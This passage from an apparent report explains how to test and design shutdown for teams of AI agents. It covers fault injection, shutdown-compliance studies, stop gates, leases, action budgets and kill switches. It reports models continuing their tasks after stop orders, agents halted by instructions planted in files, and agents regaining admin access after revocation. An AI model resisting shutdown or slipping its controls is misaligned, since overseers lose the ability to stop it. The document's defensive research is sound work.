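The later steps cover only what is on the list in step 1, so nobody will watch a nightly job that was left off it. US guidance on incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI also starts with an inventory. According to the Russian-language news report *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), the guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two federal security agencies, and it tells organisations to check their recovery procedures in advance. The normal run in step 3 can reveal omissions. If the provider's records contain a payment that did not come through any listed path, the list is incomplete.

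For step 5, testers can cause a network fault deliberately, a method called fault injection. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to study by waiting for them to happen. In *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), researchers placed small programs at the boundaries between each agent and its tools, its model and other agents. They specified the boundary, the fault and the event that should trigger it, such as a particular call. The software kept a separate log of the faults that occurred, which the researchers could compare with what their monitoring had detected.

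The fault that testers introduce has to leave the agents' own connections working. If the testers disconnected the mail gateway completely, no e-mail would go out and the stop would seem to have worked, even though the gateway never received the order. Liu and colleagues avoided this in their test with 16 machines by blocking only the connection that carried the withdrawal.

A restart can bring back an old copy of the permissions. In a test of a related problem, Zhu and Wang had a program open the permission records before the stop and try to act after it. The test would have failed if the program had acted on its outdated copy or overwritten the newer record.

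### Why an agent's reply isn't enough

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) turned transcripts of agents' work into shutdown tests by inserting a stop order and recording what a model did next. It tested seven models on 150 tasks or sessions, with six versions of the stop order inserted at ten positions in each transcript, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the order was genuine.

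| Type of work | Tests in which the model did not comply |
|---|---|
| Repairing software | 0.8% |
| Working from a command line | 3.6% |
| Recorded sessions with real developers | 1.4% |

In the first two sets, only 17% and 29% of the non-compliant responses were formal refusals or requests to postpone. Most of the others gave the next command for the task. A monitor that looked only for refusals would have missed most of the failures.

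A tester can also make the opposite mistake and count a stop when the work may still be continuing. Biyani and colleagues counted a reply of "terminate" as a stop, and in the first two sets they did not carry out the models' commands. Their figures therefore measure the decisions of single models. In the refund run, the billing agent could agree to stop while forty of its refunds were still in the provider's queue.

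### What if only some parts get the order?

If a company has 5 gateways, a stop order can reach or miss them in 2⁵ = 32 combinations. With 20 gateways, there are over a million. Testers can begin by withholding the order from one gateway at a time, then from groups of gateways that share a server, a credential or a network connection, since those are likely to fail together.

If some effects are unavoidable in these trials, the system should report, within the company's time limit, that the stop is incomplete. The most dangerous result is that refunds continue while the manager's screen shows "stopped", because she has no reason to try anything else.

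The testers should also judge each trial on the combined records of all the environments. They could give every test refund a reference number that also appears in the related e-mails, files and scheduled jobs. After the stop, they search every environment for new effects with those numbers. If the payment and mail accounts show no new activity but the nightly job in the cloud service still sends customer reports, separate tests of payments and mail would pass, and only the combined test would fail.

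Clocks in different environments may disagree. If they can differ by two seconds, an operator can't tell from the timestamps alone whether an e-mail logged one second after the stop order really came after it. Zhu and Wang avoid this problem by checking whether each service recorded the effect before or after it recorded the stop.

### What to measure

Suppose the company tests 20 agents behind 5 gateways. The order should end the refund run but leave the support team's replies alone.

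| Measure | How to calculate it | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the last effect | From the order to the last targeted effect | 4 minutes 10 seconds |
| Share reached | Agents and gateways that enforced the order, out of all those it targeted | 19 of 20 agents, 4 of 5 gateways |
| Effects after the order | Targeted effects that committed after it | 12 refunds |
| Valid work wrongly stopped | Legitimate tasks that the stop prevented | 5 of 50 support replies |
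| Safe recovery | Unfinished tasks that resumed correctly, with valid permission and no repeats | 29 of 30 refunds, with one paid twice |

No single measure is enough to show that a stop worked. A company could prevent all effects after a stop order by closing its mail and payment accounts, but this would also stop every support reply. A stop order that reaches 95% of the agents might still miss the one agent that paid all 12 refunds.

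The measured time to the last effect also depends on how long the testers watch. A test that ends after ten minutes can't detect a job scheduled for the next morning. The testers should watch for at least as long as the longest timer, retry period or credential lifetime on their list. Some tasks under the Model Context Protocol have no time limit, so no period of watching can rule out a later effect. For these tasks, the company needs evidence that every path has closed.

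Valid work can also stop because an agent obeys someone it shouldn't. In a separate test, Biyani and colleagues placed halt orders inside files and query results that the agents read, and gave the agents no way to check who had sent them. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Grok 4.6 in 15 and Claude Fable 5 in one. But when the agents could not verify genuine orders either, Fable 5 failed to comply with 23% of them on the command-line tasks, and Gemini with 4%. When the models could check signatures, Fable 5 complied with every order on those tasks. A company that tested only whether agents obey stop orders would have preferred Gemini and missed how easily an outsider could halt it.

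### Why the moment of the stop matters

Suppose a cancellation fails only while a worker is preparing a payment, and this takes up 2% of a run. A stop at a random moment then has a 98% chance of missing the fault. The chance that n independent stops hit it at least once is:

**1 − 0.98ⁿ**

For a 95% chance, n must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3, so the company needs 149 trials.

| Randomly timed trials | Chance of hitting the 2% window at least once |
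|---|---|
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 149 | 95% |
| 228 | 99% |

If a stop inside the window fails only half the time, the chance of seeing a failure in one trial falls to 1%, and the company needs 299 trials.

Evenly spaced stops are more efficient when every run has the same timing. Fifty stops, each 2% of the run later than the last, would be certain to hit the window once. But timing usually varies between runs with real models. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes tests on ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together. When researchers delayed one message between agents by one second, the run took an average of 59 seconds longer (median 6.6 seconds). Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs, but either way, a stop set for 40 seconds into a run could arrive during planning in one trial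 and during coding in the next.

Testers can aim a stop at a particular window by tying it to an event instead of sending it at a random time. Zhu and Wang's test program waited until a worker reported that its effect was ready before sending the cancellation. One such trial can replace 149 random ones, but only for a window that the testers already suspect. They still need random stops to find windows they don't suspect.

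In tests by Biyani and colleagues, models' compliance also depended on when the stop order came. On software repairs, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of the transcripts to 1.2% near the end, partly because models wrote that they had almost finished. On command-line tasks, it peaked at 4.5% around the middle. Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model, failed to comply in 21.6% of command-line tests near the start and 2.9% near the end, largely because it became less likely to treat the order as suspicious. Testing Qwen only near the end of its tasks would have made it look far more reliable than it was.

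### What do 300 successful stops prove?

Suppose the company stops 300 runs and sees no failures. If stops failed 1% of the time, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the company can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 1%. If it stops 10,000 runs a year, about 100 of those stops could fail.

The general shortcut is the rule of three. After n independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up.

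The trials have to be independent, and repeated trials of one task often aren't. If the company uses 30 tasks and stops each one ten times, all ten stops of a task may succeed for the same reason. In the worst case it has only 30 independent trials, and the limit rises from 1% to about 10%. This is why Biyani and colleagues treated each task as a unit when they calculated their margins of error. Four of their models complied with all 3,000 orders in the recorded developer sessions. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1% if every test counts as independent, or 6% if only the 50 sessions are independent.

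The result also applies only to the conditions tested. Three hundred successful stops on a working network cannot be used to estimate how often a stop fails when a gateway has lost its connection.

### Stand-down drills for teams of agents

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends what it calls a stand-down drill. The organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped all activity and can no longer access any system. The article says the organisation should run the drill while the agents are working as a team, and give them no access to real systems until they pass. Its main example is the attack on Hugging Face.

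A drill with only the billing agent would miss several of the refund company's problems. The e-mail agent might keep sending notices, or the partner's sub-agents might keep paying after the orchestrator had shut down. The company could start the drill in the middle of a full refund run and shut down the orchestrator first, so that staff have to find its sub-agents without it.

The drill can also test the staff, for example by starting with a customer's call to the support desk at night and measuring how long the report takes to reach someone with authority to stop the run. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article about defence systems, proposes that operators show under stress that they can withdraw authority from every delegated process, and that independent records confirm the result. Operators should also be able to continue essential work without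 the AI, which at the refund company would mean paying urgent refunds by hand.

Eurasia Review bases the time limit for a stop on the needs of the operation instead of using one figure for every system. When the UK AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers during its tests on 28 July, it ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. That may be acceptable for an isolated experiment, but a billing agent that pays two refunds a minute would pay another 120 in an hour.

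### Test cases for stale permissions

An agent may try to act on a permission that someone has already withdrawn. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) includes this situation in its design for an "agentic living lab". The lab would test agents on complete services, such as a trip from booking to final payment, and track who authorised each action and what the parties still owe one another. A real person, a recording of earlier decisions, a fixed rule or another agent could play the customer or the approver.

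Four of their test cases apply directly to stops:

| Situation | In the refund company | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| The permission is out of date | The billing agent asks to pay under a withdrawn permission | The system refuses, reserves no money and records the refusal |
| A person withdraws permission during the run | The manager withdraws it, and the agent then asks to pay | The system records her decision and refuses the payment |
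| A new agent takes over | A replacement receives the old billing agent's notes after the old permission has ended | The system refuses until the replacement has its own permission, but keeps the record of refunds the company owes |
| The outcome is uncertain | A payment request went out and no reply came back | The system records the outcome as unknown and checks before paying again |

The third case is easy to overlook because a company that replaces a faulty agent wants the new one to continue the work. If the new agent receives the old one's permission along with its notes, it can repeat whatever the manager was trying to stop.

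Another rule is that the system must check everything again before it resumes an action that was on hold. Suppose a refund is waiting for a document, and the manager withdraws the agent's permission before the document arrives. The system must then refuse the refund. If it resumed the old request without checking, it would pay the refund.

Wang and colleagues recommend counting refused attempts separately from unauthorised actions that went through. They also count how often an agent passes decisions to a person when it doesn't have to, since an agent that refers everything to the manager can look safe while taking up her whole day. If a program stands in for the manager, its speed can affect the result, because an instant reply leaves out the 16 seconds that people typically needed in Hossain and colleagues' approval experiment. Wang and colleagues advise repeating the test with a different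 stand-in and reporting whether the conclusion changes.

Their test program produces the correct decision in all seven cases they have released, including the four above. But it never sends an action to a system, so it cannot show that a refused payment is blocked. To test that, the refund company would have to run the same cases through its own gateway and a test payment account. Wang and colleagues have not yet built the lab and report no results for real agents.

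### A certificate that nothing more can happen

Even a well-designed test covers only the runs in it. After a real stop, the manager wants to know whether this particular permission can still cause an effect. Zhu and Wang's certificate of quiescence is meant to settle this without waiting to see whether something happens. For the refund run, it would work as follows:

1. **The cut.** The ledger that issues permissions retires version 7 of the refund permission. From then on, nobody can grant, pass on or enlarge a permission under version 7. In the same step, the ledger fixes the list of services that must report and the list of messages already sent between them under that version.
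2. **The local barriers.** The cut doesn't stop work that is already under way. The payment provider, the queue and the mail service each have to learn of the cut and install their own barrier, which refuses any later request under version 7.
3. **Receipts for late effects.** The provider must issue a signed receipt for each refund that it accepted between the cut and its own barrier.
4. **Pending work.** Each service finds unfinished work that depends on version 7. It ends the work or moves it to another valid permission, without changing or enlarging the job.
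5. **Messages in transit.** Every message on the list from step 1 needs exactly one final answer. A listed service accepted it, a barrier refused it, or it expired.
6. **The verdict.** Each service signs a report, and a separate verifier combines them.

The fifth step is necessary because local reports can each be accurate but give a false picture when combined. Suppose the queue has just sent its last refund job to a worker, and the job hasn't arrived. The queue and the worker can both correctly report that they hold no refund jobs, even though the refund is still pending.

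Comparing totals wouldn't solve this. If the queue sent 40 jobs and received 40 answers, one job might have two answers and another none. The verifier therefore matches individual message numbers:

**messages sent = messages listed at the cut = messages answered**

It then reaches one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | What the evidence shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | Every path on the list has closed, and every late effect has a receipt | All services have reported, and two late refunds have receipts |
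| Not quiescent | At least one path is known to be open | A worker still holds a refund job |
| Indeterminate | No path is known to be open, but evidence is missing or contradictory | The mail service hasn't replied |

A known open path determines the verdict even when other evidence is missing. If the worker still holds a job and the mail service does not respond, the verdict is "not quiescent", and the manager can start with the worker. Neither a time limit nor repeated attempts can change either of the other two verdicts to "quiescent".

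Because of this caution, the verdict can stay indeterminate forever if a provider reveals too little, even when nothing is pending. The manager would then have to decide what to do without a certificate.

The certificate also depends on a complete list. If the company forgot to list the nightly cloud job, the verifier could declare the permission quiescent even though the job could still send its report. Stop tests and certificates therefore complement each other, because a test can reveal a path that nobody listed, and a certificate can cover effects that occur long after a test ends.

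### How is this different from termination detection?

Computer scientists have long studied how to tell when a computation spread across many machines has finished. Even when every machine is idle, the computation may not be over, because a message still in transit could start one of them again. Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten developed a method for computations that spread from one starting point, and Friedemann Mattern developed methods based on counting messages. K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport showed how to take a consistent snapshot of a system, including the messages between its machines.

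Zhu and Wang borrow the principle that messages in transit must be accounted for, but they ask about a permission instead of a computation. The answers can differ in both directions:

| Situation | Has the computation ended? | Is the refund permission quiescent? |
|---|---|---|
| The refund permission has no open path, but the e-mail agent is still answering support questions under another permission | No | Yes |
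| Every agent is idle and no messages are in transit, but a timer will pay a refund at midnight under the old permission | Yes | No |

Termination detection would make the manager wait for the support team in the first case and falsely reassure her in the second. It also only detects whether work has ended, while the barriers in Zhu and Wang's method block further effects.

### How good is the evidence for the certificate?

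Zhu and Wang wrote 17 test cases and registered the correct outcome of each before running them. Their program produced the registered outcome in all 17, including the cases in which a barrier blocked an effect that cancellation alone had let through. In the 11 cases that led to a verdict on the permission, the verdict was quiescent in six, not quiescent in three and indeterminate in two. The indeterminate cases involved a service that revealed too little and a missing barrier.

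They also wrote a second program to check the records of each case. It shares no code with the first and has its own list of correct outcomes, and its results matched on all 17. They then produced 44 faulty records. In one, they moved the sending of a message to after the cut. They recalculated the digital fingerprints that would normally reveal a change, so the checker had to detect that the events themselves broke the rules, and it rejected all 44 records.

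These results show that the programs follow the design in the situations the researchers thought of. The same two people designed the method, chose the cases, decided the correct outcomes and wrote the checker. If they misunderstood how payment providers behave, both programs would contain the same mistake and their results would still match. The tests also had no effects beyond harmless entries in a local file.

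The rule of three can't be used to estimate a failure rate from the 17 successes, because the researchers chose the cases deliberately. Even 17 successes in independent random trials would not have ruled out a failure rate of about 16%.

Zhu and Wang also prove mathematically that the verifier never wrongly declares a permission quiescent, whatever the order of events. The proof covers far more situations than the tests, but it assumes that the list is complete, that every barrier works and that providers report truthfully. A company could test some of those assumptions by having an outside team run randomly timed stops against a real provider's test service and then search for effects the certificate missed.

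## Which architectures keep a stop effective, and at what cost?

If a test shows that refunds continue after a stop order, the company has to change its system. It can put a check in front of every payment, issue permissions that expire automatically, limit the number of agents, or prepare to cut the agents off from the network and the model. Each measure works only under certain conditions, and most can also block legitimate work.

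### A gate outside the framework

In Khan's tests, actions took effect during a pause or after a cancellation because the framework had already started them. His fix, SoundGate, is a separate program between the agents and the outside world. Each tool has a wrapper, a short piece of code that sends SoundGate a request before the tool acts. The tool continues only if SoundGate returns "release".

Each request names the run, identifies the effect with a key such as "refund for order 1047", and states whether a person must approve it. The gate then applies these rules in order:

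1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released this effect in this run, it refuses the duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the effect, it refuses.
4. If the effect needs approval, it holds the request until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the effect.

In the refund run, these rules would prevent a restarted step from paying the same 20 dollars twice, because the second request would have the same key as the first. A worker that kept running after a cancellation might finish its calculations, but the gate would reject its payment request. The gate could not recall a payment it had released just before the cancellation.

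SoundGate holds individual effects, not whole runs. It reliably enforces the company's approval rule, but it doesn't hold effects that the rule leaves out. If the company requires approval only for refunds above 1,000 dollars, the gate will still release a faulty 200-dollar refund while the manager considers a larger one. To hold the smaller refund too, the company has to require approval for it.

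Each refund also needs its own key, and a restarted step must reuse that key. Otherwise, the gate treats a repeated refund as a new one or blocks a different refund as a repeat. Khan suggests building keys from the content of the action, such as the order number, but the order number alone would give two refunds owed on the same order the same key.

### Why does the check have to be separate?

When an approval request and a payment are on parallel branches, a framework can make the payment wait its turn in the schedule, let it go through during the pause, or rely on a separate admission check. Khan argues that these are the only options, because the payment is either delayed or not, and any delay comes from either the framework's schedule or something outside it. A framework therefore can't run effects fully in parallel and pause them reliably without a separate check.

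Developers could build the check into the framework itself. Khan prefers an external gate because a company can install it without waiting for several groups of maintainers to change their software. A company with few approvals might reasonably make its payments one at a time instead.

### How well did SoundGate work?

Khan repeated his 1,200 live runs with every consequential action going through the gate. None leaked an effect during the pause, compared with 215 runs without the gate. The gate also stopped every leak when he ran GPT-4o with LlamaIndex Workflows and LangGraph.js.

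Only 215 of the 1,200 runs tested the gate, because in the rest the model never made the parallel request that causes a leak. By the rule of three, 215 independent successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.4%, compared with 0.25% for 1,200.

Khan tested whether SoundGate interfered with legitimate work, since a gate that blocked everything would have prevented every leak too. GPT-4o handled the same 20 simulated shop conversations from τ-bench with and without the gate. The gate released all 20 changes the agent requested. Its checks took a median of 1.1 milliseconds and at most 3.3, while a typical conversation took more than half a minute.

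The agent did worse with the gate than without it in five conversations and better in three. Khan attributes these differences to ordinary variation in the models' behaviour, which is plausible because the gate refused nothing. Still, 20 successful releases are too few to rule out a wrongful refusal rate as high as 14%. The test also approved every action automatically, whereas a person who takes 16 seconds to answer would add about 15,000 times as much delay as the gate.

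Khan also used a model checker to test the gate's rules against every possible order of requests, decisions and cancellations in small systems. The largest had about 75 million states, and the checker found no violation. A separate proof covers any number of runs and effects. Both results apply to a mathematical model of the rules, not to the software a company would install.

Khan ran the model and the program side by side on 12 million random operations, and their answers always matched. This is a strong test, but it doesn't prove that the program always follows the model. The verification exposed two errors that ordinary testing had missed, one of which could make the gate release the same held effect twice. The proof doesn't cover the network connection, the operating system or the code that stores data. Nobody else has yet reported a test of the gate.

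### One path outside the gate

SoundGate's guarantee depends on complete mediation, which means that every request must pass through the gate. Suppose the company puts wrappers around its payment and mail tools but forgets an old script that issues store credits. The manager cancels the run, and the gate blocks every later refund. The billing agent then uses the script, and customers receive credits ten times too large. The gate's log shows no problem because none of those requests passed through it.

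The wrapper takes only 22 lines of Python. Finding every tool that needs one is more work. Khan supplies a program that searches for unprotected tools, but it can miss those that the software calls indirectly or that are in third-party code.

The operating system can expose such omissions. In one set of tests, Khan blocked every network connection except the one to the gate. An unprotected tool then failed with an error the first time it tried to make an outside connection. The gate worked with all five Python frameworks under this restriction. Other restrictions blocked unapproved file changes and communication through shared memory. All these methods require Linux.

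A payment tool that can reach only the gate can't reach the payment provider, so a real company would need a trusted program to carry out the payments that the gate releases. Khan's confined tests didn't cover this step because they had no outside provider.

The gate also has to check each payment at the last moment when it can still stop the payment, because queued work may not be checked again. The company's gate can't control the partner's agents unless the partner sends those agents' payments through it.

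### Permissions that run out

An expiring permission, often called a lease, ends unless the issuer renews it. Leases are useful when a stop order may not reach every gateway. If the manager tells the issuer to stop renewing an agent's lease, even gateways that didn't receive the stop order will refuse the agent once the lease expires.

An agent that takes 2 actions a minute under a 15-minute permission can take up to 30 more actions after its manager orders it to stop. If the order comes at a random point in the 15 minutes, the average is 15.

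An action budget instead limits how many actions an agent can take. Once the agent has used its budget, it has to ask the issuer for more, and the issuer can refuse. If the agent has 5 actions left when the manager intervenes, it can take at most 5 more, however fast it works.

A company can use both limits and let the permission end when the agent reaches either one:

**Further actions ≤ the smaller of v × T and n**

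Here v is the number of actions per minute, T is the time left in minutes, and n is the number of actions left.

| Agent's speed | 15 minutes left | 5 actions left | Both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 action every 5 minutes | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 actions a minute | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 actions a minute | 1,500 | 5 | 5 |

The budget matters most for fast agents, while for a slow agent the time limit may be stricter.

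#### Revocation as a problem of outdated copies

Parakhin (2026), an engineer at the identity company Okta, compares these limits in *The Bureaucracy of Speed* to the problem of cache coherence in computer design. Each processor may keep its own copy of data from shared memory. When one processor changes the data, the other copies become outdated, and cache coherence rules determine how the other processors find out. Parakhin treats an agent's credential as a copy of a permission and a revocation as a change to the original.

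The March 2026 study simulated four ways for an agent to lose its permission. In the main scenario, a sales agent performed 100 operations per tick, the simulation's unit of time, and the issuer withdrew the agent's permission at the start.

| Method | Calculation | Operations after the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| The issuer notifies the agent | 100 × a delay of 5 ticks | 500 |
| The agent checks at intervals | 100 × 24 ticks | 2,400 |
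| The permission expires | 100 × 60 ticks | 6,000 |
| The agent has a budget of 50 operations | 50 | 50 |

The budget allowed 120 times fewer operations than the time limit, but that ratio depends on the numbers Parakhin chose. A permission that expired after half a tick would have allowed only 50 operations, the same as the budget. Nothing in this scenario was random, so all ten repetitions gave identical results. They confirm the arithmetic but don't test it against a real system. The calculation for regular checks also uses a network delay of one tick, although the scenario sets it at five, which would change the prediction to 2,800.

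The ranking changed in two scenarios with slower agents and some randomness. In the first, ten banking agents had passed permissions down a chain, and these had to be withdrawn. Notifying the agents worked best, with an average of 15 unauthorised operations, compared with 30 for the time limit, 32 for the budget and 35 for regular checks. In the second, a monitor detected unusual activity and triggered the withdrawal. Regular checks worked best, with 11 operations, followed by the budget with 16 and notification with 108. The time limit allowed 2,951, but only because the permission lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation ended after 300.

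Parakhin simulated at most ten agents, with an issuer whose information about permissions was always correct. Under those conditions, the study suggests that a budget reliably limits the number of actions, though other methods sometimes allow fewer.

#### What the limits miss

Five actions can still do great harm. Parakhin notes that a compromised agent could save its remaining operations for the most damaging ones, and a payment agent could use all five for transfers of $50,000 each. The company could cap the total amount. It also has to decide what counts as an action, because a single request can start a batch of 1,000 payments.

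Smaller limits need more renewals. An agent with a budget of 10 operations has to contact the issuer five times as often as one with a budget of 50. Renewals also make the agents dependent on the issuer. If the issuer is unavailable for 20 minutes, every agent with a 15-minute permission will stop, including the healthy ones.

Neither limit removes information an agent has already obtained. An agent that has read 50 customer records still has their contents after its permission ends.

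### Agents that start other agents

Some agents can create sub-agents on their own, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) points out. A stop then has to reach agents that may not have existed when the run began. Recursive shutdown passes the order down the whole tree:

1. The company's software blocks the creation of new agents in the run.
2. The orchestrator receives the order and sends it to its sub-agents, which send it to theirs.
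3. Each agent stops its own work and waits for its sub-agents to confirm that they have stopped.
4. The orchestrator reports success only when every confirmation has arrived.

Without the first step, an agent could start a new sub-agent just after sending the order to the existing ones, and the new one would never receive it. Waiting for confirmations prevents a false report of success. In Parakhin's model, an agent that has passed on its permission stays in an intermediate state until all the recipients have acknowledged the withdrawal, so if one never replies, the manager sees that the shutdown is incomplete.

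A lifespan limit stops an agent even if a stop order never arrives, because the software that runs the agent ends it at a fixed time. The deadline has to cover the agent and all its sub-agents. If each sub-agent gets a new one-hour limit, an agent can start a successor in its 59th minute, and the work can continue indefinitely. A sub-agent should therefore get only the time its parent has left. Agents do hand over work in practice, as one did during the attack on Hugging Face.

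A population cap limits the number of agents in a run. Suppose an orchestrator starts three sub-agents, each of those starts three more, and each of those does the same. The run has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 agents. If each has a budget of 5 actions, they can take 200 actions after a stop. A cap of 10 agents would reduce this to 50, and the shutdown order would have to reach fewer agents.

A cap on how many agents run at once doesn't limit their total actions if agents can replace themselves. Ten agents could each use 5 actions, end, and make room for ten more with new budgets. The company can prevent this by taking each sub-agent's budget out of its parent's. If the orchestrator has 5 actions left, it and all the agents below it share those 5, no matter how many agents it creates.

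All of these limits slow down large legitimate jobs. After a serious outage, a refund run capped at 10 agents may take all night, and a lifespan limit may end it before every customer is paid.

### Cutting off the network and the model

An order to stop does little if the agent can keep using its tools, as Homeland Security News Wire points out. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August 2026 after several incidents in which AI systems acted without authorisation. According to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt agents immediately. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that this includes cutting off their access to the network and the infrastructure that runs the model. The NCSC also recommends short-lived credentials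 and networks that block connections by default.

The two cut-offs stop different things:

| Cut-off | What it stops in the refund run | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Network | The billing agent can't send new requests to the payment provider | The provider can pay refunds it has already accepted |
| Model | The billing agent can't decide on its next action | Tools that are already running, queued refunds and timers |

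Cutting the network can make the rest of the stop harder, because shutdown orders, cancellations and logs may use the same connection. The company should be able to send cancellations to the provider and the partner from a separate system that the agents can't use.

The NCSC advises organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs before they choose its controls. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, adds that organisations should not rely on the model's built-in safety features. The NCSC plans to replace its provisional advice with formal guidance.

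#### Can an agent override a kill switch?

*Setting up an AI agent correctly part 2*, advice from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, describes a kill switch as a control that immediately removes an agent's access to a company's systems. The advice claims that the switch "cannot be ignored or overridden" because it is outside the AI's reasoning.

The first part of this is reasonable, since a model can't persuade conventional software to leave a connection open. But the agent may still be able to access a switch that is outside the model's reasoning. OpenAI's staff revoked the credentials of agents that had taken over an internal service, and later agents regained administrator access.

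Vendors have a commercial reason to describe their controls favourably. An executive at the software security company Checkmarx told Professional Security that the company had been building agents with the kinds of controls the NCSC recommends "for a while now". He also said someone must be able to stop an agent immediately, "without a meeting". That is good advice, but it isn't evidence that a product can stop an agent that quickly. A buyer should ask how many actions still took effect after the vendor triggered the stop in a test, and whether the test included a disconnected gateway and work already in a queue.

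### When do several layers help?

A company can combine these measures so that one catches what another misses. Suppose it has four controls, and each misses half of all attacks. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all four is:

**0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or 6.25%**

If one fault disables all four controls, every attack gets through while the fault lasts. At the refund company, the gate, the action budget, the monitor and the network switch might all run on one server or trust the same administrator account. An attacker who took over that account would face no working controls.

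Shared faults can matter even when they are uncommon. If s is the chance that a shared fault is present during an attack, the share of attacks that get through is:

**s + (1 − s) × 0.0625**

With a 10% chance of a shared fault, the result is about 15.6%, and the shared fault accounts for nearly two-thirds of that. Adding a fifth independent control would lower the result to 12.8%, while halving the chance of the shared fault would lower it to 10.9%. The company would therefore gain more by moving one control to a separate server and account than by buying another.

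Controls can also fail together when they don't share a server. If all four look for bank details by their format, they will probably miss the same attacks, and together they may miss nearly half the attacks. Controls that fail under different conditions add more protection. Parakhin argues that a faster agent can do more damage before a time limit expires, but that speed doesn't help it exceed an action budget. Parakhin therefore advises against giving fast agents time-limited permissions, though a company could still add a time limit to a budget to restrict slow agents. Both limits would still fail if the issuer kept renewing a permission that the manager had withdrawn.

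To find shared faults, the company can list the server, administrator account, network connection and permission record that each control needs. It can then disable these one at a time in a test and see how many controls stop working.

### What should happen when the gate fails?

The gate can become a single point of control, so the company has to decide whether a gate that stops responding should block every action (fail closed) or allow them all (fail open).

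If the gate works 99.9% of the time, it is unavailable for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If the refund run pays 2 refunds a minute throughout, the company has to either delay about 86 refunds or pay them without a check. Delaying them is usually better, since a late payment is easier to correct than a wrong one. But when an agent needs to close a leaking valve, blocking the action could cause the harm that the gate is supposed to prevent.

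An attacker who disables the gate can act freely if it fails open, or halt the company's work if it fails closed. The company could set the rule separately for each type of action, for example by blocking payments but still letting agents look up orders when the gate is down.

SoundGate fails closed. When Khan killed the gate during a test, the next action did not take place. The gate can also save each decision to disk before it responds, so it still blocks duplicates and cancelled work after a restart. This raises the typical delay from well under a millisecond to 7 to 11 milliseconds. If part of the saved record is damaged, the gate may not start until someone repairs the record.

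Running several copies of the gate reduces interruptions. In one demonstration on a single machine, Khan ran three copies and killed the lead copy. Another took over within 1.9 seconds and still blocked a duplicate of an effect released before the crash. When he added a network delay of about 10 milliseconds to imitate copies in different places, the median check took 21.5 milliseconds. The mathematical verification does not cover the software that coordinates the copies.

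A working gate can also delay a run if nobody answers an approval request. Khan built an optional timer that rejects a held action when time runs out, and in his test a later approval could not release the action. The timer prevents an endless wait, but the gate also refuses the same request if an agent resends it. To pay the customer after all, someone has to submit the refund as a new effect with its own key.

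### How can a run stop without leaving work half done?

An abrupt stop can prevent new harm and still leave a mess. A safe state is one in which the work can stay for as long as necessary without causing further harm. For the refund run, it depends on when the stop arrives:

| When the stop arrives | Problem if everything halts | How to reach a safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Before the provider reserves money | None | Stop |
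| After the reservation, before the payment | The money stays reserved | Release the reservation |
| After the payment, before the ledger entry | Someone may pay the refund again | Record the payment |
| After a payment of the wrong amount | The customer has too much money | Record it and ask for the difference |

In three of the four cases, reaching a safe state requires another action, which conflicts with a rule that blocks every effect after a cancellation. Under SoundGate's rules, for example, the gate would block the ledger entry as well as the next refund if both belonged to the cancelled run. The company could submit the closing actions as a separate run that is permitted only to make ledger entries and release reservations. Conventional software should carry out these actions where possible, since the agent that caused the fault may make it worse.

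Compensation is a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as asking a customer to return 180 dollars. The customer may refuse or may have already spent the money. Khan describes another system, Atomix, that builds compensation into the way agents use tools. It delays the effects that can wait and, if a group of actions fails, runs compensating actions for those that have already taken effect. Actions that nobody can offset, such as sending an e-mail, need a check beforehand.

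When a payment has several stages, the company must decide which one needs the manager's approval. If the manager approves a reservation but later rejects the payment, SoundGate blocks the payment and leaves the reservation in place. Khan suggests requiring approval at the stage that can't be reversed. The company then needs a compensating action for each earlier stage, and the gate should check those actions for duplicates too. Otherwise, a program that restarts during the clean-up could ask the same customer for 180 dollars twice.

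### The architectures compared

| Architecture | Failure it addresses | Condition it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| External effect gate | Actions that go through during a pause, after a rejection or cancellation, or twice | Every path to an effect passes through the gate | Effects already released, and approval rules that cover too little |
| One action at a time | Parallel actions that go through during a pause | The framework holds back every branch that could have an effect | Slower work, and workers that continue after a cancellation |
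| Expiring permission | A stop order that never reaches a gateway | The issuer refuses to renew, and every gateway enforces the deadline | Fast agents can do a lot before the deadline |
| Action budget | Fast agents that act before an order arrives | The system counts every action, including those of sub-agents | A few very harmful actions |
| Recursive shutdown | Sub-agents that outlive their orchestrator | A complete list of agents, and a block on new ones | Queued work and agents run by other companies |
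| Lifespan limit | Agents that never receive a shutdown order | Sub-agents inherit the deadline, and outside software enforces it | Harm before the deadline, and long jobs that end too early |
| Population cap | More agents than a stop can reach in time | Replacements don't receive new budgets | Harm by the agents within the cap |
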